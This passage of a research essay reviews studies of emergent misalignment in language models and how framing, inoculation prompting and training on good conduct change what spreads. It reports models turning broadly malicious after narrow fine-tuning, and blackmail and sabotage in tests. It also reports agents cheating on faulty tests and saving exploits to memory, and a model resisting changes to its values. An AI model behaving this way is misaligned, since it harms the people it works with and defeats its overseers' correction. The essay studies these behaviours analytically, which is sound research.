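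Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that had become more active in GPT-4o after training on bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open models, and strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with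 those features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues recorded a model's activity when its system prompt told it to be evil and when it told it to be kind, then subtracted one average from the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the resulting list of numbers a persona vector. Narrow fine-tuning on bad examples moved models in the direction of such vectors.

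None of this explains why training would make a model bad in general rather than only about medicine. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that general badness is a more stable solution than narrow badness and fits the training data better. This is plausible, because a model that gives terrible medical advice but good advice about everything else also has to learn which questions are medical. Similarly, a model that is supposed to be cruel only to subagents might have to learn to tell them apart from everyone else.

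### The distance account

Li and colleagues think that talk of personas makes emergent misalignment more mysterious than it is. In their view, a model generalises from bad examples in the way it generalises from any others, most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance inside the model, before any bad training. When a model reads a prompt, its activity at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Let *a* be the list for a test prompt, and let *c* be the average of the lists for all the training prompts. The distance between them is

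*d* = 1 − (*a* · *c*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*c*‖).

The dot again stands for the product of two lists, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction is called the cosine similarity. Subtracting it from one gives a distance of 0 for lists that point the same way, 1 for lists at right angles and 2 for lists that point in opposite directions. For example, with two-entry lists and *c* equal to (1, 0), a test prompt at (3, 4) is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 from *c*, and one at (0, 2) is at a distance of 1.

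The researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on the medical, financial or sporting advice, in 12 combinations. They gave the models 822 real user prompts that someone could answer harmfully, and another AI scored the responses from 0 to 100 for evil. Responses tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no relationship (−0.07).

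The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages, which makes distance look like a better predictor than it is. Averaging cancels noise, as it does when a tester averages many acts to measure a trait. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts would produce one of −0.73 across groups of 20. The researchers also reported the layer of each model that gave the best result, although other layers showed the same pattern.

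Distance therefore helps identify which kinds of prompt are risky, but it is poor at predicting whether a particular prompt is. It also failed to predict the effect of rewording a question or adding a few random tokens at the end. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made better predictions with a fuller description of the model's activity. Using only the model's representation of each question before the bad training, they predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well it would answer afterwards.

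The best evidence for the distance account comes from changing the form of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for tips. The usual test questions are conversational. Training on code produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on the same content written as advice. If the model were only inferring a character from what the assistant recommends, the form should have mattered less.

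They also compared fine-tuning with prompting a model to be evil, either through an instruction in the system prompt or by placing eight evil answers before the question. If fine-tuning just switched on an evil persona, all three methods should have produced evil in similar places.

| | Average correlation with distance | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 28 |
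| Evil system prompt | −0.08 | 50 |
| Eight evil examples | 0.43 | 17 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. That seems right if a persona has to take over completely. But a system prompt that tells a model to be evil applies equally to every question, while fine-tuning may teach a model to adopt an evil persona only in some circumstances. The average correlation for the system prompt also hides large differences between the four models. The correlation was −0.66 for one model, slightly stronger than for fine-tuning, and 0.69 for another.

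Their attempt to remove misalignment raises a stronger objection to the idea of a single bad character. They took a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, and subtracted the direction in its activity that seemed to represent misalignment. This reduced the rate to 1.3%. When they instead subtracted the corresponding direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%, so the two kinds of training had evidently not strengthened the same thing.

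Distance is also an incomplete explanation. It can help explain why a question about boredom is riskier than a request for a translation, but not why the model responds to boredom with malice rather than just being unhelpful. The persona account explains the malice better. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a model could learn a bad character that emerges mostly in contexts like those it was trained on.

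Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. When asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, but it never did so when the question was about a road trip. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked for ways to make quick money in the maritime industry, and never when the industry wasn't mentioned. The misalignment spread beyond recipes, but in these tests it appeared only when the question involved fishing or the sea. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas".

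Domingues and colleagues point out that each account is based on a different mix of datasets, models and training methods, so researchers can't use the existing results to test the accounts against each other.

### Whether the spread comes from too much training

The amount of training on bad examples may matter as much as their content. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and trained further copies on secure code for comparison. They saved the models every few steps to see whether the skill or the misalignment appeared first. To test the models, they used 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would go after the person with a gun.

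Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, the last saved version of the model that still seemed safe had learned, on average, 93% of the skill. In five of those runs, the researchers could have stopped training when the model had learned at least 90% of the skill and showed no detectable misalignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment mostly results from training for too long.

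By contrast, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, on average when they were only 39% of the way through learning the task. No model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because bad medical advice is much closer in meaning to their questions about harm than insecure code is. That fits the distance account, and it means stopping early works best when the trained harm has little in common with the harm a developer is worried about.

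"Safe" here means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference from the secure-code models. The models may have been changing before a difference was detectable. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly grew steadily as models got better at imitating the bad data. None of the several training schedules they tried on bad financial advice produced a model that learned the advice as well but behaved meaningfully better.

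The studies also differ on the effect of model size, perhaps because they tested different ranges. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 that came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues, whose largest model had 70 billion, found no clear relationship. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made two very large Qwen models less aligned. If larger models do become more misaligned, experiments on small open models will underestimate the risk in the large models that companies are likely to use to manage other agents.

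### What this predicts for a model that threatens subagents

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the shaping claim, which would train a model to mistreat AI systems or animals and then test how it treats people. The closest work, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), trains models in compassion, not cruelty. The poisoned fish experiment doesn't test the claim directly either, because it varied the setting of the harm and not the kind of victim. For now, predictions have to come from accounts of how other harms spread.

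Take a model that a developer has fine-tuned on thousands of transcripts in which a manager threatens to delete its subagents. On the persona account, the effect depends on what sort of manager would do this. Suppose that before training the model treats the assistant as 98% likely to be civil, 1% likely to be cruel, and 1% likely to be a manager who is decent to people but sees subagents as tools. Suppose also that a civil manager would make a threat in 0.1% of transcripts, and each of the others in 50%. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

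| Kind of manager | Before training | After one threat | After two threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 98% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Cruel | 1% | 45.5% | 50% |
| Sees subagents as tools | 1% | 45.5% | 50% |

Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows the limits of adding data. Two threats are enough to rule out the civil manager, but more threats won't distinguish the cruel manager from the one who sees subagents as tools, because both make threats equally often. Only the details of their behavior can distinguish them. A manager who keeps up the abuse after the subagent has complied is probably cruel, while one who makes a single matter-of-fact threat and moves on may just want the work done. So the persona account predicts that training on gratuitous abuse will endanger people more than training on threats that serve a purpose. It also predicts that the harm will appear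 in unrelated conversations, since a cruel manager is presumably cruel outside work too.

The distance account predicts harm wherever a prompt resembles a manager's prompt, without appealing to motives. An exchange with a human freelancer who is late with work is probably close to the training data, and a customer's question about vitamins is probably far from it. The people most at risk would then be those the model manages, rather than those it serves. A tester who used the standard questions about wishes and boredom might find no harmful behavior. Less of the abuse should also carry over if the training transcripts consisted of structured commands and the model spoke to people in ordinary prose.

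A developer could measure those distances before doing any training. It might also be able to compare gradients, since their product determines whether rewarding threats makes harm to humans more likely. Reddy and colleagues measured something close to this for insecure code. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example matched the gradients of the model's later malicious answers better than a randomly chosen secure example 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both models were already misaligned when the researchers took these measurements, so the results don't show that gradients could have predicted the misalignment.

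How early in training the harm spreads probably depends on the kind of mistreatment. Threatening a subagent is close in meaning to threatening a person, as reckless medical advice is close to other ways of endangering people. A model trained to threaten subagents would therefore probably start harming people early in training, and stopping early would not prevent it. Deleting a rival agent's files is a technical act, more like writing insecure code. If training on it leads to other harms at all, it may do so only after the model has nearly mastered the task, which would give the developer a chance to stop in time.

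These predictions assume that the model trains on nothing but mistreatment. In practice, developers would mix such transcripts with many polite conversations, which could hide the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when they asked it to answer in a template that looked like code. A model that had learned both to threaten subagents and to be polite to customers might likewise do well on every test involving customers. To find the problem, a tester would have to put a person in the subagent's place.

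## Whether framing and training in good conduct change what spreads

If threats help a manager agent get its work done, its developer may be unable to keep every threat out of the training data, but can change what the training prompt says about them. If the prompt presents harshness as part of an exercise, the model might learn to be harsh in that exercise rather than cruel in general. The best evidence that framing can have this effect comes from models that learned to cheat.

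### Cheating with permission

Reward hacking is cheating to earn a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognizes a test and prints the expected answer. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to reward hack during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. The models went on to misbehave in other ways, an example of emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that hacking was allowed, reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

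MacDiarmid's team also trained the model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behavior. This eliminated the emergent misalignment, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). The result suggests that the effect of rewarding an act depends partly on what the model takes the act to mean.

Inoculation can separate two habits even when they always occur together in the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both. But when every training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

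They then used the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. Each time, adding one sentence greatly reduced the broad misalignment. But once the sentence was gone, the models still did what the examples had taught them, such as writing insecure code. Inoculating a manager agent in the same way might therefore make it safer for people but no gentler with its subagents.

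### Whether permission is what matters

These results seem to imply that harshness will spread less if the training prompt presents it as permitted rather than as cruelty, but this is doubtful because Tan and colleagues reduced the spread with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which presents the act as evil. A milder prompt, which described the model as often writing code with subtle errors but otherwise being helpful and honest, also reduced it. A similar prompt with no mention of errors did not.

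Tan and colleagues suggest that a prompt works by making the bad behavior less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model in general. A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. To raise the probability of a threat from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, training has to raise its log-odds by

ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)).

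Suppose an AI manager makes threats 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time under a prompt that calls for threats, and training raises both rates to 99%. The log-odds have to rise by 9.2 under the ordinary prompt but only by 2.4 under the other. The second increase is about a quarter as large, which leaves less room for side effects on how the model treats people. This calculation is the same whether the prompt describes the threats as a permitted exercise or the manager as a brute.

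Other findings fit this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that bring out more of the unwanted behavior before training lead to less of it afterwards. A developer can therefore compare many prompts before training on any of them. But effective prompts can be harder to find for well-behaved models. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to bring out bad advice often failed, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best one told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". If a model refuses to threaten its subagents even when told that it may, it would be hard to inoculate with permission alone.

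The prompt's meaning could still matter, because a model told that it is evil can attribute its bad behavior to the instruction rather than its own character. On either explanation, harshness that the prompt accounts for should spread less than unexplained harshness.

Cruelty may also be harder to inoculate against than cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues think inoculation interrupts an association, learned from the training text, between an act and bad character. Dubiński and colleagues add that it probably works less well when the association is strong. They note that reward hacking is a fairly mild offence, and that more bad behaviour remained after inoculation in their own experiments, which used insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. Those experiments also used a different training method from MacDiarmid's, so the comparison is weak. But if people judge beating a cat more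 harshly than cheating in an exam, and models have learned from what those people write, the effect of training in cruelty could be difficult to contain.

### How inoculated behavior returns

The main problem with inoculation is that a prompt can bring the misbehavior back. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined the models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These models had seemed not to become broadly misaligned. But when the researchers put ordinary questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, even though the request said that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers.

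In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. When asked its name in the format of those 90 examples, a model trained without inoculation said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time. When tested with it, the models said they were Hitler in nearly every answer, excluding one model that the researchers left out because inoculation had failed. The models did so in many answers even when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

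A developer might train a manager agent with a note that it may threaten its subagents in this exercise, then deploy it with a rule that managers must never threaten anyone. The two prompts share most of their important words, so the rule could bring out the behavior it forbids. The developer would have to test for this, because the effect varied greatly between copies in the Hitler experiment and a differently worded inoculation prompt produced far fewer triggers.

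The training method also affects how much misalignment comes back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they later gave it the same prompt with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that didn't reason first, and 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning. MacDiarmid's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering, which may be partly why inoculation worked so well for them.

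Ordinary safety training has a similar weakness. After MacDiarmid's models had learned to cheat, further training on polite chat eliminated their misbehavior in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents. If a developer trained a model to bully subagents and then trained it on examples of courtesy to customers, the model might be courteous to customers but still dangerous to the people it works with as an agent.

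### Compassion for animals

If training a model to do harm changes how it acts elsewhere, training it to be kind might too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this by training Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about animal welfare. Another model generated the roughly 2,700 documents, which included memos, research abstracts and news articles. They described competent institutions as naturally taking animal welfare into account, but did not tell the reader to care about animals. For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a second copy of Llama on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers.

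They measured compassion with a 26-question test. In one question, a farmer asks how to schedule the spraying of 1,200 acres of corn, and part of the score depends on whether the answer mentions harm to animals, which the farmer didn't bring up. Another model graded the answers. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals, and tested them again.

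| Unrelated examples after the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' 36-point advantage had vanished after 5,000 unrelated examples, partly because the other copy improved by 11 points, even though none of the new examples were about animals. Part of the score evidently reflects how well a model answers questions in general. The untrained base model scored 10.2%, and ordinary question-and-answer training alone raised this to between 17% and 20%.

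The comparison also doesn't show that documents teach compassion better than conversations do. The copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, about 27 times as much as the 0.19 million for the copy trained on conversations. The documents were longer, and the copy trained on conversations learned only from the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to the form of the text alone.

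A different comparison suggests that some of the compassion lasted. The researchers trained another copy on documents about urban density, a subject with similar political associations but no connection to animals. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal test, and the urban copy scored 44.8%. So the animal documents no longer had an advantage over animal conversations, but they still had one over documents on another subject.

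Most relevant here, Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the copy trained on animal documents showed more compassion for humans than the urban copy, both before further training (*p* = 0.007) and after it (*p* = 0.009). The documents never mentioned humans as objects of compassion. If this result holds up, concern for one kind of victim can spread to another, just as Kant feared cruelty could.

But the human test is a weak basis for that conclusion. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe it as having 15 questions, but the categories they list add up to 20. Only five questions concern human compassion, including one about how to stop a homeless person from begging outside an office. The others are controls or are about things like seeking power or trading compassion for ability. Five questions cover very few of the ways a model could treat someone badly, however many times the researchers ask them. A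 low *p*-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference, and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

The models also often drifted into gibberish or other languages, because they had so little training in answering questions. When a parent asked about a transgender daughter, the control model's reply accused the parent of not answering "the earnest question", while the compassionate model's reply said it was a tough and emotional time for both of them. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect fluency rather than concern.

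Even if the difference is real, it may not have come from concern for animals. The instructions for writing the documents included the claim that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. A model that learns that AI assistants are empathetic could show people more empathy without first becoming kinder to animals. In a separate experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI systems made the model noticeably more compassionate toward animals than documents that didn't. The study therefore doesn't isolate how a model's treatment of one kind of victim affects its treatment of another, which a test of the shaping claim would have to do.

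One possible drawback was that the copy trained on animal documents deferred less to users and seemed more reluctant to accept changes to its values. It did no worse on standard tests of seeking power or resisting correction. Still, a developer who trained agents to care about each other would need to check whether they became harder to correct.

### Teaching reasons for good conduct

Anthropic has used similar methods on much larger models and tested their actions rather than their statements. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up the company's blackmail experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

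The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Some of these temptations involved mistreating another AI. In one example, an AI that inspected fishing boats was about to compete with a rival system for all the repair work in the region. In emails, staff suggested sabotaging the rival. The AI refused, even though it believed the rival's hasty inspections endangered crews.

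The refusals worked much better when the model also explained its values. Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to be open and respect established rules. They then removed the instruction before training. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They conclude that a model learns more from admirable reasons than from good behavior alone. The persona account of emergent misalignment predicts something similar. An agent that leaves a rival alone may be decent or may have been busy with another task, and an explanation helps distinguish the two.

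Training so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in a broader set of automated audits, so the researchers tried conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma. In one, the security architect of an electricity grid asks whether to let automated defenses act without a person's approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to pick the threshold itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misbehavior on the test as much as 85 million tokens of examples of the AI resisting temptation, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

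Small differences in the quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, not much better than before this training. So learning to talk about ethics was not enough to improve the model's behavior much.

Training on documents also changed behavior in situations the documents didn't describe. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, which also rewarded harmless behavior. That reward may explain why the benefits lasted, whereas the compassion in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's small model mostly faded. Anthropic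 also reported that teaching a model the content of its specification, a document describing how it should behave, improves how it generalizes from later alignment training.

These experiments make it more plausible that a model has something like a general character that training can improve. But before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Developers often name agents after their jobs, so a manager agent with such a name might not treat other agents as Claude would.

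Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He examines models' internal activity partly to help developers predict what training will do. His claim is a judgement about Anthropic's experience, not an experimental result, but it is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their best datasets came from many attempts, and several of the others barely helped.

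Harm seems to spread more easily than good conduct, since 6,000 insecure code samples were enough to make GPT-4o broadly malicious. The calculation about threats suggests that one reason is that another example of good behavior changes a model little if it already behaves well 90% of the time. Good examples should change the model more when they are surprising. Kutasov and colleagues say that training on good responses reduces misbehavior more if the training prompt tells the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals. If such a prompt lowered the chance of a good response from 90% to 20%, training would have to raise the log-odds by 6.0 instead of 2.4 to reach 99%.

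Dubiński and colleagues describe a related method, recontextualization, which Ariana Azarbal and others developed. The model produces responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then is trained on those responses paired with a prompt that permits it. For a manager agent, this would mean collecting civil messages to subagents and training on them under a prompt that allows threats. Inoculation leaves harsh messages in the training data and is meant to limit what the model learns from them. Recontextualization would instead train the manager to stay civil even when it has permission to be harsh, so the method doesn't depend on the model keeping harsh conduct separate from civil conduct.

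### Influence between agents without retraining

Other agents' behavior can also change an agent's conduct without changing its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted.

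That comparison exaggerates the teammate's effect, because the teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96% and GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this resistance may depend on the model version or the setting.

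Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that appeared to have been approved. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also measured internal activity in a small open model, on a scale where 0 was its state when working alone and 1 was its state when told that cheating was allowed. The activity measured 0.49 after the model saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label. A cheat also shows agents how to pass the test, so permission isn't the whole explanation. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated.

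Telling an agent during training that an act is allowed can reduce how far the act spreads to other situations, but telling it the same thing in everyday use makes the act more likely. A developer who then told a manager agent that threats were acceptable would probably just cause it to make more threats.

Vaid's results also support the idea that an agent's own record can shape what it does next. When agents saw a cheat falsely presented as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect apparently did not last beyond the conversation.

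Bad conduct can last longer if agents save what they learn. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to get false ones accepted. One saved the method in its memory for future runs, and others copied it into their reference files. Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw outright and another 5% did so after first refusing, while 24% reported it. One agent that changed its mind had seen others cheat without consequences and decided the threat in its instructions was a bluff.

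None of these agents mistreated anyone, and Vaid's experiments used only programming tasks, so it is unclear whether threats would spread between agents as cheating does. If they did, the timing of any objection could matter. A teammate's warning reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning when the cheat had been accepted. A manager agent that has seen a colleague's threats produce accepted work might be similarly hard to dissuade from making threats.
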